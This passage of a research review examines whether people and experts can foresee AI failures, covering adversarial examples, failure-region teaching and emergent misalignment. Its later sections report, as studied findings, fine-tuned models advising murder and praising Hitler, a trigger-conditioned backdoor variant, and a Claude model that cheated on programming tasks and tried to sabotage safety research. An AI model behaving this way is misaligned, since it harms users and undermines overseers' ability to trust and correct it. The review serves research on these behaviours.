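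In *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (2023), a catalogue of ways to involve people in building models, Andersen and Maalej state that to trick a model, people must understand what it has learned and when it is likely to fail. The crowd workers tricked the model with much less understanding. They had to explain each success, and the worker who wrote about the goose guessed that the word "believe" had led the model to treat the statement as ambiguous. Replacing "believed they knew" with "knew" would have been a simple test of this guess, but the procedure ended once the model had made a mistake, so a worker could earn a bonus even if their explanation was entirely wrong.

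### More tasks, and what the rates leave out

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) presented an online platform that extended the same method to other tasks, and reported results for four of them. Confirmed failures made up 33% of the examples for judging what follows from a text, 34% for answering questions about a passage, 35% for judging whether a review is positive, and 44% for detecting hate speech.

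The first figure is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment. It covers 170,294 examples, and about 169,000 of these seem to be the ones that Nie and colleagues collected, of which 9.5% fooled the model. Even if every new example had fooled the model, the overall rate would be only about 10%, so the two papers must have counted differently. Kiela and colleagues also warn that their rates are not necessarily comparable between tasks. The fall from 18% to 8% under a single procedure is therefore better evidence than the higher figures from the platform.

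The hate speech project used trained analysts instead of crowd workers. After each of four rounds, the researchers retrained the model on everything the analysts had found, and its error rate fell. For about half of their later entries, the analysts also changed a few words so that the correct answer flipped, which helps locate the edge of a failure region.

People attempting the review task wrote more varied sentences when they edited a real review than when they wrote from scratch, although both groups could test whatever they liked. This is a small piece of evidence that imagination limits people's search for failures.

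The error rate on adversarial examples, which people write to fool a model, doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. The examples may also be unnatural, and the people writing them can spend so long on one weakness that they neglect others. Kiela and colleagues cite a study in which training only on adversarial questions made models worse at normal ones.

All of these percentages come from classifiers built between about 2011 and 2021, so they are weak evidence of how often someone could make a 2026 language model fail on an everyday task. Even with a better model, finding failures would not show that people had anticipated them. If a model failed on only one attempt in 1,000, a million attempts would still produce about 1,000 failures, even if nobody foresaw any of them.

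### Imitating a model's mistakes

To find out which failures people imagine, researchers have to keep them from searching a model for failures. In *Wizard of Errors*, Jansen and Colombo (2022) did this by having ten design students, all of whom had used machine learning in at least one project, act as the model. Designers sometimes test a product before its software exists by having a person secretly produce the outputs, and Jansen and Colombo wanted to know whether students in that role could make realistic mistakes.

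The imaginary product was a kitchen worktop that recognises ingredients. Each student watched a video of 12 ingredients going into bowls and chose what the model would output for each one. They did this twice, aiming for 50% accuracy and then for 70%. Besides the correct answer, they could choose from four kinds of error:

- a similar item, such as salt for sugar
- a wild error with no visible connection, such as a carrot for sugar
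- an error caused by looking at the wrong part of the scene
- no answer at all.

The students mostly chose similar items and rarely chose wild errors. They said an unrelated answer felt unnatural. One also found it strange to give no answer, "because I know what it is".

The students also relied on their own sense of what is hard to recognise. Their outputs were wrong for coconut oil 85% of the time (17 out of 20), compared with an average of 32% for the other ingredients. One student explained that they had never used coconut oil and weren't sure what it looked like. The students thought eggs and carrots would be easy because of their distinctive shapes, and did not consider that a carrot might be grated. They also gave the model higher confidence when it was right, whereas a real model can be just as confident in a wrong answer.

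The study describes what a few students imagined, but not how accurate they were, because nobody ran a real image classifier on the same video. The students may have been right to choose similar items most of the time, since several of the vision models that Xu and colleagues tested often made the same mix-ups as people on mildly distorted pictures. It is more doubtful that they were right to use their own difficulty as a guide, because *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, a study of how people and image classifiers can correct each other, includes pictures that were fairly easy for the classifiers although at most one person in six got them right. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) report from their earlier work that people tend to assume an AI reaches its decisions as they do.

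This assumption can still work well on ordinary photographs. *When will AI misclassify?* (2023) describes five experiments with natural adversarial examples, which are unedited pictures that image classifiers get wrong. For example, a classifier might label a bird casting a shadow as a sundial. Participants could predict which pictures the classifiers would get wrong and what the wrong labels would be. They had no outputs to learn from, so their success is better evidence of anticipation than any number of failures found by trial. However, they were given the pictures and only had to judge them, whereas a developer who wants to foresee the sundial mistake must first think of a bird casting a shadow.

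### Guessing the label of an adversarial image

People can do better than chance at guessing a model's answers even for pictures designed to fool it. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) used several kinds of these pictures, including abstract patterns that the network AlexNet had confidently labelled as everyday objects. They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to the pictures and asked them to guess those answers. In the first experiment, people chose between the machine's label and a random label from another picture, and picked the machine's label 74% of the time. They also did better than chance when the alternative was the machine's second choice, such as "pretzel" instead of "bagel" for a round golden blob.

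For most of their experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported the share of participants who matched the machine more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often participants matched the machine on average.

| Participants' task | Participants counted as above chance | Average agreement with the machine | Chance level |
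|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between its label and a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Choose between its first and second choices | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Choose from 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Match a label to one of eight pictures resembling television static | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Say which wrong digit it saw in an altered handwritten digit | 89% | 16% | 11% |

With 48 labels and 48 pictures, random guessing produces one match on average. Anyone with two or more matches was therefore counted as above chance, as were half of those with exactly one. By this method, 45% of people guessing at random would be counted as above chance. None of the 335 people who took either version of the 48-label test matched the machine on half or more of the pictures.

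In one version, people had to think like a machine, while in the other they just had to say what each picture looked like. People agreed with the machine on about 10% of pictures in both versions. Since the instruction to think like a machine made no visible difference, people probably picked whichever label the picture most resembled, and were right when the machine had responded to the same resemblance.

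Dujmović and colleagues then tested how much people's agreement with the machine depended on the other labels offered. They took ten of the pictures and offered four labels for each. When the three alternatives to the machine's label were random, 100 participants agreed with the machine 50% of the time. For another 100 participants, the researchers chose alternatives that shared some visible feature with the picture. One picture, which the machine labelled a volcano, contained a glowing orange curve, so the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance, although the machine had selected its own label from 1,000 with more than 99% confidence.

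The choice of pictures also mattered. Agreement was high for a few that plainly depicted the object, such as a chain-link fence. The researchers made new static-like pictures and asked people which of three the machine had taken for a given object. People did no better than chance on any of them.

These results leave open the possibility that people have some insight into adversarial images. The researchers used their own judgment to pick tempting alternatives, which makes the test unusually hard, whereas random alternatives make it easy. Reviewers of *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* pointed out that agreement is significantly above chance even in the new analysis, and asked whether this supports the original paper's modest conclusion that intuition is a better guide than people had thought. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations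 influence both human and machine perception*, also found that some alterations meant for machines influence people.

But someone trying to foresee a failure has no list of alternatives, so neither choice of alternatives matches that situation. Zhou and Firestone accept that people probably could not name the machine's answer without some idea of the options. They also doubt that anyone could name it when the alterations are spread thinly over every pixel, as in a well-known photograph of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon.

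### From single failures to failure regions

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models. The tester starts with a list of abilities the model should have, such as handling negation or recognising that two names refer to different people, and uses templates to write many cases for each. In a user study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not. The people without it could have written the same tests, so part of their difficulty was knowing what to test.

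Other tools group a model's errors automatically and leave a person to work out what each group has in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 people 40 groups of pictures and asked them to form hypotheses about where an object detector did badly. Two grouping algorithms gave some benefit over a simple baseline, but participants still had trouble forming hypotheses. If a detector fails on several pictures of skis on snow, for example, the cause could be the skis, the snow or the lighting, and a person has to test the detector on more pictures to find out which.

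Finding a failure is harder still when nobody has thought to check for its cause. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained image models to rely on shortcuts planted in the data. They tested whether three kinds of explanation would reveal the shortcut to a user who did not already know about it. The explanations were ineffective, especially when the shortcut was hard to see, as with a slight blur in the background. Some also indicated a shortcut in models that did not use one.

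### Which failures people imagine

People seem to imagine a model's failures mainly by thinking of things that look alike and things they would find hard themselves. For example, they expect a model to mistake sugar for salt, or to struggle with coconut oil because they would. This can be enough to predict mistakes on strange photographs in which one thing visibly resembles another. But it gives them no reason to suspect that a faint blur or a picture of static would cause a mistake, so they wouldn't think to try these inputs and are unlikely to find such failures by hand.

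People can find failures that they had not imagined but that make sense once seen, such as the missed page of hate speech against dwarves and the model's mistake about the goose. The searchers had no reason to try those inputs before thousands of others. A written list of abilities to test can give them one, as CheckList's users found, but only for weaknesses that someone has already thought to list.

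The share of people who find a failure on their first attempt, before seeing any output, would measure anticipation better than the number of failures found, for both written rules and learned models. Researchers could also have people write down a reason for each attempt, then test those reasons on new inputs. This would distinguish a tester who knew that the classifier mishandles hospital visits from one who found that failure by trial and error.

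## Whether explanations and written descriptions of errors help

Someone who has found where a model fails can write a description of the failure for other people. The owner of the refund shop might tell her staff, "Don't trust the classifier when a customer mentions a hospital." This is an explicit rule about a learned model. Staff who know the rule only need to recognise when it applies, without having to imagine the failure themselves. This can work only if the failures follow a pattern that someone can describe in a sentence.

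### Simple and random failure regions

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how two properties of a failure region affect people's ability to learn it. One is parsimony, or how simply the region can be described. The refund classifier's failure region is parsimonious if it fails whenever a message mentions a hospital, but if it fails on hospital visits by customers who paid cash and also on sale items bought online, the description is longer and harder to discover.

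The other property is stochasticity, meaning how loosely the errors follow the description. A classifier that gets every hospital request wrong and every other request right has no stochasticity. If it gets 85% of hospital requests wrong and 15% of the others, even a clerk who knows the pattern will sometimes misjudge whether it is right. Errors can also look random to a person who cannot see the feature that causes them.

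Participants played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. They could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if right and cost 16 cents if wrong, or press a button that computed the right answer but paid nothing. The researchers decided at random which objects counted as defective, so participants could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

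In one game, Marvin failed on every small circle. One participant first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She learned to override it on those too, made another mistake on a red one, and only then began overriding it on all small circles. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

People scored lower when the region combined two patterns, such as red squares and small circles, instead of one, and when the objects had more visible features. They learned more slowly when Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects in the region and never outside it, but the share of participants who chose correctly still rose during the game. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects inside the region and 15% of those outside, that share stayed near 50%, although someone who knew the rule would have judged Marvin correctly 85% of the time.

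The payments may explain part of this failure. Outside the region, accepting Marvin's answer was worth an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, down from 4 cents, so participants had less reason to trust it. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to remove careless ones, which probably makes people look like better learners than they are.

### Teaching people where an AI fails

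A teacher could speed up this learning by choosing the examples. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) tested this with questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty participants worked through nine questions. After each one, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting questions, then wrote down a lesson. A correct lesson named a topic, such as "AI is bad at soccer".

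Half of the participants wrote the right lessons. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about the type of question, and 11 wrote irrelevant ones. In a second group of 50, who studied examples chosen by an existing explanation method, only 14 found the right lessons.

Participants then answered 15 new questions themselves or let the AI answer, without seeing its answer first. Answers were scored from 0 to 100 by how closely their words matched the correct answer. People who had written accurate lessons scored 62.8, and the rest of the taught group scored 53.5. The teaching may not explain the whole gap, because more careful people may have both written better lessons and answered better. The whole taught group scored 58.2, hardly more than the 57.6 scored by people who had no lessons but could see the AI's answers.

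Mozannar and colleagues first examined a real question-answering system but found only a few small failure regions, so they simulated a system with clearer failures. Half of the participants still missed a pattern that had no exceptions.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a later study of real systems, used a program to write the lessons. The program represents each case as a point, with similar cases close together, and looks for neighbourhoods where people trust the AI too much or too little. A language model describes each neighbourhood. The program then searches for cases outside the neighbourhood that seem to fit the description and cases inside it that do not, and the language model revises the description. For example, the language model narrowed a description from highways at night to uncongested highways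 at night after the program found a similar picture of a busy city street.

Participants practised on an example from each region, then read a description of the region and saw how accurate the AI was there. Some looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs. Others used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to help them answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects.

| Condition | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on MMLU |
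|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with the AI and on-screen advice, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with the AI, lessons and on-screen advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points in this table (5.2 in the paper's introduction), but had no effect on MMLU. Whenever a case fell into one of the regions, people saw on-screen advice about whether to rely on the AI. This advice did not significantly improve accuracy on either task, and may have reduced it on MMLU.

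### Why the lessons did not help with exam questions

People knew much less than the AI about the exam questions, so a participant who correctly distrusted its answer often had no better one to give. Final accuracy therefore cannot show whether the lessons helped people anticipate failures. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem and two other possible ones: that the model's errors had no pattern worth teaching, and that the program described the patterns badly.

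To look for patterns, they sorted questions into groups and calculated two numbers for each group G:

coverage = errors in G / all errors

error ratio = errors in G / right answers in G.

If a model makes 200 errors, and 50 of them are on a set of 120 geometry questions, geometry has a coverage of 25% (its share of all errors) and an error ratio of 50/70 ≈ 0.71 (wrong answers divided by right answers). The researchers considered a group worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, which means the model gets at least one in three of its questions wrong. For GPT-3.5, the groups worth teaching included every mathematics subject in MMLU and two health subjects that contained 36.7% of its errors on health questions.

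The automatic descriptions were a more likely cause. The 2023 method's descriptions were rated from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the known patterns, and they never averaged more than 3.25 for any model and set of questions. Descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important. Giving GPT-4o all of a model's errors and asking what they had in common usually worked better.

People also have trouble writing such descriptions. Johnson and colleagues used new pictures to check their participants' hypotheses about where an object detector fails. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the detector's accuracy on matching pictures was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on the object. Of the 136 hypotheses they could check, 51% were correct. The share was 49% with one grouping tool and 73% with the other, compared with 35% for random collections of errors. Hypotheses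 that fitted most of the pictures in a group were no more likely to be correct than those that fitted few. For instance, a group might contain many failures on broccoli on pizza even though the detector does well on most other pictures of it.

Stringham and colleagues then gave the 2023 lessons on MMLU to 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. They asked participants only whether they would use the AI for each question. After the lessons, 18 of the 20 were better at anticipating the AI's failures, and the average gain was large, at 0.88 standard deviations. However, participants judged the same questions before and after, and no group repeated the test without lessons, so some of the gain may come from thinking about the questions twice.

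The lessons also misled people on some topics. Accuracy at anticipating failures fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning questions, apparently because participants applied descriptions to questions that didn't match them.

### Descriptions and warnings beside each case

People don't have to decide whether a description of an AI's errors applies to a case if the system shows it next to each case it covers. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people, who detected fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. They told participants who had an AI's help that it was 90% accurate, but they had fixed its answers so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five in one weak group and one of five in another. For reviews, the weak groups were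 very short texts and texts with more than three exclamation marks. When a case from a weak group appeared, some participants also saw the AI's accuracy for that group.

People who had both the AI and the descriptions did better than people without an AI on the review and bird tasks, but not on the satellite image task, where people were already about 90% accurate alone. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher on any of the three tasks than that of people who had the AI without descriptions.

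With reviews, the improvement came mainly from ordinary cases, where people relied more on the AI. The descriptions made no detectable difference on the groups of reviews where the AI did badly. This is surprising because a review is either real or fake, so participants could have been right about four out of five reviews with many exclamation marks by always reversing the AI's verdict. The descriptions did help with woodpeckers. People could tell two species apart without the AI, did worse when they saw its wrong answers, and recovered when they also saw how often it confused the two.

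A warning about a specific output can be more useful. In *RuleEdit*, Lee and Teo asked 21 health workers and students to judge stroke patients' arm movements with the help of a neural network. In one condition, participants also saw the results of three simple rules, each comparing a measurement of the movement with a threshold. The system highlighted cases where the rules and the network gave different results.

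Participants judged about 68% of cases correctly before they saw any AI output. Their accuracy rose to 69.7% with the network's output alone and to 82.0% with the output and the rules, higher than the network's own accuracy of 71%. With the rules, participants rejected 62% of the network's wrong outputs, compared with 42% without them, and accepted more of its right ones.

This is one of the clearest benefits in any of these studies, but it isn't quite evidence that participants got better at anticipating errors. The network had already answered when they learned that it might be wrong. The rules also gave them a second assessment of the patient, which could have improved their decisions even if they learned nothing about the network.

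In the second part of the study, participants changed the rules to correct the system's errors. Their edits improved performance for the patient in question by 36.4% when they could preview how each change would affect similar cases, and by 11.5% when they saw only the predicted change in performance. But when Lee and Teo pooled the edits across patients, those made with the preview of similar cases lowered performance by 5.1%, so rules that described one patient's errors well did not describe the network's errors well in general.

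### Explaining single answers

Developers often explain a model's individual outputs, hoping that people will learn how it works. Descriptions of its errors are less common. In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation with their networks for film reviews and incomes, and only two results were statistically significant. LIME, which approximates a network near one input with a simple weighted sum, improved people's predictions about the income network by 11 percentage points. Prototype explanations, which show a similar known case, improved counterfactual simulation, in which people predict a network's output after its input is changed, by 9.5 points.

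Even these results are uncertain. The study included 20 comparisons, and about one would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance if no explanation worked. The margins of error were around 10 points, so the study could also have missed moderate benefits. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped. They rated a combination of four methods among the best, but it did not clearly improve their predictions.

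Language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose, but these explanations may not help people much more. When Hong and Roth showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, the accuracy of the volunteers' predictions about the altered questions rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Such explanations may therefore make users much more confident in their predictions about a model without making those predictions much more accurate.

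The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helps when it applies directly to the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned free or cheap school lunch programmes, which a volunteer could use to answer a follow-up about who is guaranteed lunch. Other explanations did not cover the condition that the researchers had changed. Some distracted people with a plausible detail. For example, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, so one volunteer assumed it would call police work dangerous.

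### When another model does the predicting

Testing explanations on people is slow and expensive, so researchers, including Hong and Roth, often use a language model in place of the user. Explanations improved the accuracy of the weaker of their two model judges by about 30 percentage points and that of the stronger by about 15, compared with two points for people. The judges could decline to infer an answer, while people always had to guess, so some of the judges' improvement may come from answering more often. When a judge and a person had seen the same question, they made the same yes-or-no prediction only about 60% of the time, so an explanation that helps a judge may not help a person much.

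A judge can also score well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier was wrong on half the texts in each test, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, judges scored above 70% when they were given only the task and the class names. To reach 70%, a judge must match at least 40% of the classifier's wrong outputs, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The judges apparently made many of the same mistakes as the classifier because the same texts were hard for both.

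For three of the four judges, explanations raised these scores only slightly, and the quality of the explanations hardly seemed to matter. For a classifier that sorted biographies by profession, one explanation associated dentists with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and another listed academic words such as "professor" as evidence against the label. Both kinds led to the same average score, 71.2%.

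Researchers can try to prevent this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1", but an explanation can then score well by revealing which label means "surgeon". Poché and colleagues built explanations that contained only the class names and so gave no information about how the classifier reached its decisions. These explanations beat every other concept-based method in the test.

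### People, information or failure regions

People's limitations are part of the difficulty. Half of the participants in the 2021 study by Mozannar and colleagues missed a perfectly regular pattern, and Stringham and colleagues' participants applied descriptions to cases they did not cover. More information can also make people worse at noticing a large mistake, as it did in the apartment experiments. But people learned most of Marvin's simpler failure regions by trial and error, and they predicted GPT-3.5's failures better after lessons, even though the lessons were based on flawed descriptions. So when a weak model's errors follow a pattern, the main obstacle seems to be that nobody has given users an accurate description of it.

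There may be no short description of a better model's errors. Stringham and colleagues also sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each one required. Five skills met their standard for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Only one skill met it for the stronger GPT-4o, and that skill accounted for 11.2% of the model's errors. A user who avoided problems requiring that skill would have had no warning of the other errors, and would have given up as many as two right answers for each wrong one avoided.

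Other ways of sorting the problems might reveal larger patterns, and the researchers left out one skill with 0% accuracy because it would have distorted the analysis. Both models date from 2024 or earlier. But the result fits two other findings, that the real question-answering system had a few small failure regions and that RuleEdit's corrections did not carry over between patients. So as a model improves, its remaining errors probably become harder to describe in a rule that people can remember.

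Automatic failure predictors don't need such a description, because they can combine many weak signals from inside a model. A developer could use one to warn people about individual cases, much as RuleEdit did. But those warnings come only after a case has arrived, so a hospital could not use them to decide in advance which kinds of patient it should not use the system for.

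## Expert forecasts of how training will change a model

A developer who plans to fine-tune a model cannot test the new version yet, so she needs a forecast from someone who understands training. AI researchers should make better forecasts than most people, but they rarely write them down before seeing the results. Some did in the winter of 2024–25, for an experiment involving flawed computer code.

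### What insecure code did to GPT-4o

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Every answer in the training data contained code with a security flaw and no warning about it. In one example, the user asked for a function that copies a file, and the code also gave everyone on the computer permission to change the copy.

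The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests, as the researchers expected. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told a bored user to look through the medicine cabinet for something to make them feel woozy, and it advised a user who was fed up with her husband to have him killed. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

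The team measured misalignment by asking the models eight open-ended questions many times and having another copy of GPT-4o judge the answers. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave them about 50% of the time after the same training. The team had picked these eight questions partly because they brought out the behaviour. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned GPT-4o's rate was 6%.

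The researchers also trained models on other datasets to find out what caused the change.

| Fine-tuning data | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning | 20% misaligned |
| Secure code for the same requests | Hardly any misaligned |
| The same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example for a security class | Hardly any misaligned |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | Few misaligned, although the model now helped with harmful requests |
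| Insecure code if a trigger appears in the request, secure code otherwise | Misaligned only when the trigger appears |
| Number sequences with bad associations, such as 666 | Misaligned mainly when the question has the format of the training data |

The same flawed code had very different effects depending on whether the user had asked for it, so a forecast that bad data makes a bad model would have been too crude.

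### A survey taken before the announcement

Before releasing the results in February 2025, the team surveyed AI and safety researchers who had not heard about them. Respondents rated how surprising each result on a long list of possible experimental results would be, without knowing which ones were real. According to Owain Evans, who supervised the project, respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

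Hiding the real results in a list was a good precaution, because asking about one strange result would have hinted that it had happened. But the published accounts of the survey do not give the number of respondents, the full list or the ratings. Later descriptions also give the survey different weight. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a 2026 conference paper, calls it "a pre-registered survey of experts", while Evans told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that it was "a little survey". Researchers who pre-register a study normally record their questions and planned analysis before collecting data, but Evans's accounts establish only that people answered before the team announced its results.

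The most important missing figure is how surprising respondents found the invented results, which did not happen. Suppose they rated the real results 8 out of 10 for surprise on average. An average of 4 for the invented ones would mean that their expectations about fine-tuning were badly wrong, but an average of 8 might only mean that they found most of the list strange. A surprise rating is also not a probability. Someone who thought a result had a 10% chance of happening could call it highly surprising without having been very wrong.

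Evans and his colleagues ran the survey because they already had a striking result. Nobody surveys experts about the many cases in which fine-tuning teaches a model its task and changes nothing else. The survey is therefore evidence that experts can miss a large effect of training, but it cannot show how often they do.

### Whether the result was obvious

When the team announced its findings, some people replied that they were unsurprising. They argued that a model trained to harm users in one way will naturally harm them in others.

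Such replies are hard to take at face value because of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975. He had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it ended. Those readers judged that ending more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

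The survey avoids this problem because respondents answered before they knew the outcome. It cannot show that any particular critic would have been wrong, since the critics may have understood fine-tuning better than the respondents. But the history of the discovery is also evidence against the critics. Evans told Daniel Filan, host of an AI safety research podcast, that people could probably have found the effect in much older models, perhaps even the original GPT-4, yet nobody had noticed it before November 2024.

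The team itself found the effect by accident. They had trained a model to write insecure code to test whether models can describe their own behaviour, and when they asked it to rate its alignment from 0 to 100, it gave a low score. Jan Betley, the first author, wondered whether the score was accurate and began asking the model open-ended questions. Evans at first suspected that the training had simply broken the model.

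Readers can test a claim that a result was obvious by asking what else the same reasoning predicts. In the *Peer Review File* published by *Nature*, one referee found it very surprising that training a model on insecure code led it to express hatred of humans. Another found it unsurprising because a 2024 paper had shown that a single direction in models' activations controls whether they refuse harmful requests. If so, training on a narrow dataset could make a model stop refusing harmful requests of any kind.

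But the referee's argument predicts that the model will help people who ask for something harmful. The insecure-code model usually still refused such requests, and it gave malicious answers to people who had asked for nothing harmful. The control models that the researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests did the opposite. The argument therefore fits those control models better than the insecure-code model, whose behavior it was supposed to make obvious.

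The other referee mentioned a closer precursor, the "Waluigi effect", an informal idea named after a video-game villain. It holds that training a model to have a good character also makes the opposite character easier to bring out. However, Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a model that had never had the training that gives a chatbot its helpful character, so such training cannot be the whole cause. Evans said he knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted the result.

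### Forecasts by people who knew about the effect

Forecasting became somewhat easier once there was an example to reason from. In February 2025, the pseudonymous commentator Janus predicted that stronger models of the same kind would show stronger effects, and GPT-4.1 later did. This was one correct guess in a long public discussion, so it doesn't show that commentators were generally reliable.

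Other follow-up results would have been hard to predict even for someone who had read all the earlier work. Replies to reviewers in the *Peer Review File* cite a 2025 study in which training a model to cheat on real programming tasks made it more deceptive but not broadly misaligned. Evans described a later experiment at Anthropic in which a Claude model learned to cheat on some of its programming tasks during fairly realistic training. The misbehaviour spread beyond those tasks, and the model tried to sabotage safety research.

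Evans also gave an example in which the developer seems to have had no warning. AI companies keep "helpful-only" models, which answer every request, to measure what a model could do without safeguards. Anthropic discovered that some of its helpful-only models had unintended malicious tendencies. The original experiment would not have led Anthropic's staff to expect this, because the control model that complied with harmful requests had shown very little misalignment.

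### Why training favoured the broader change

The 6,000 examples are compatible with at least two models, one that writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful and one that is malicious in general. To forecast the result, an expert had to know which one training would produce, just as someone reading the refund shop's records has to know whether the model will learn to use the date or the receipt.

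Evans suggests that a language model has learned from its original training text what sorts of characters exist. That text contains many people who are bad in several ways, but hardly anyone who is kind and honest about everything except Python code. Making the assistant generally more malicious may therefore be the easier way for training to make insecure code more likely. He presents this as an intuition.

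*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* tests a version of this idea. The researchers did manage to train a model that misbehaved only on the narrow task, but they had to add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)],

which measures how far one set of probabilities, P, is from another, Q. Here it discouraged the model from changing its behaviour outside the task. Compared with this narrow solution, the general one fitted the training data better, and small disturbances to the model damaged it less. It also had more influence on the model's predictions of ordinary text. These measurements help explain why training usually ends up there, but the researchers could make them only after training both versions.

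Two papers from the summer of 2026 dispute how general or mysterious the effect is. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that a developer can predict where it will appear from the model's activations before fine-tuning. They averaged the activations for the training prompts to get a vector c, recorded the activations v for each test prompt, and calculated the distance

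d = 1 − (v · c) / (|v| |c|).

After fine-tuning, models gave more malicious answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the Spearman correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the malice of the answers averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. (A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and −1 means that one is the exact reverse of the other.)

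This is closer to a forecast than most explanations of emergent misalignment, because a developer can calculate the distance d before training. But Li and colleagues report the correlation from the best layer of each model, and a developer would not know in advance which layer that was, although many other layers showed the same pattern. The figure of −0.73 comes from prompts chosen because a malicious model could plausibly answer them in a harmful way, though they also report results for an unselected set. The distance ranks prompts by how badly the model will answer them if training makes it malicious, whereas the people in Evans's survey had to judge whether training would make the model malicious at all.

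In the same paper, researchers rewrote datasets in a different format while keeping their content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into program functions that return the same advice. The new format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. An expert who judged a dataset only by how harmful its content was would have made the same forecast for both versions and been wrong about at least one.

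Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also found that superficial features of the training data matter. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to fix the model, since the second round of risky advice no longer made it misbehave. But the researchers noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

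They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work claimed. Their experiment supports this less well than it supports the claim that the quick cure was not real, because the first round of risky advice did produce emergent misalignment. It also covers only one model and mainly one dataset. Still, the researchers almost drew the wrong conclusion because they had not thought to control for a difference in answer length.

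Experts do not yet agree on what happens inside the model either. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, models trained on different harmful datasets develop the same internal direction for general misalignment. Li and colleagues found very similar directions in models trained on medical and financial advice, but the direction in a model trained on insecure code had almost no similarity to them. When they removed the insecure-code direction from the medical model, it misbehaved more, so someone who relied on the first finding to repair a model could have made it worse.

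### Predicting one kind of misbehaviour from another

A developer might accept a rougher forecast. For example, if a model trained on bad medical advice gives unsafe medical answers 60% of the time, how often will it give unsafe advice about home repairs? In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice or on sycophantic answers, which flatter users and agree with them too readily. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings, then compared the rate of bad answers on the training topic with the rate on other topics.

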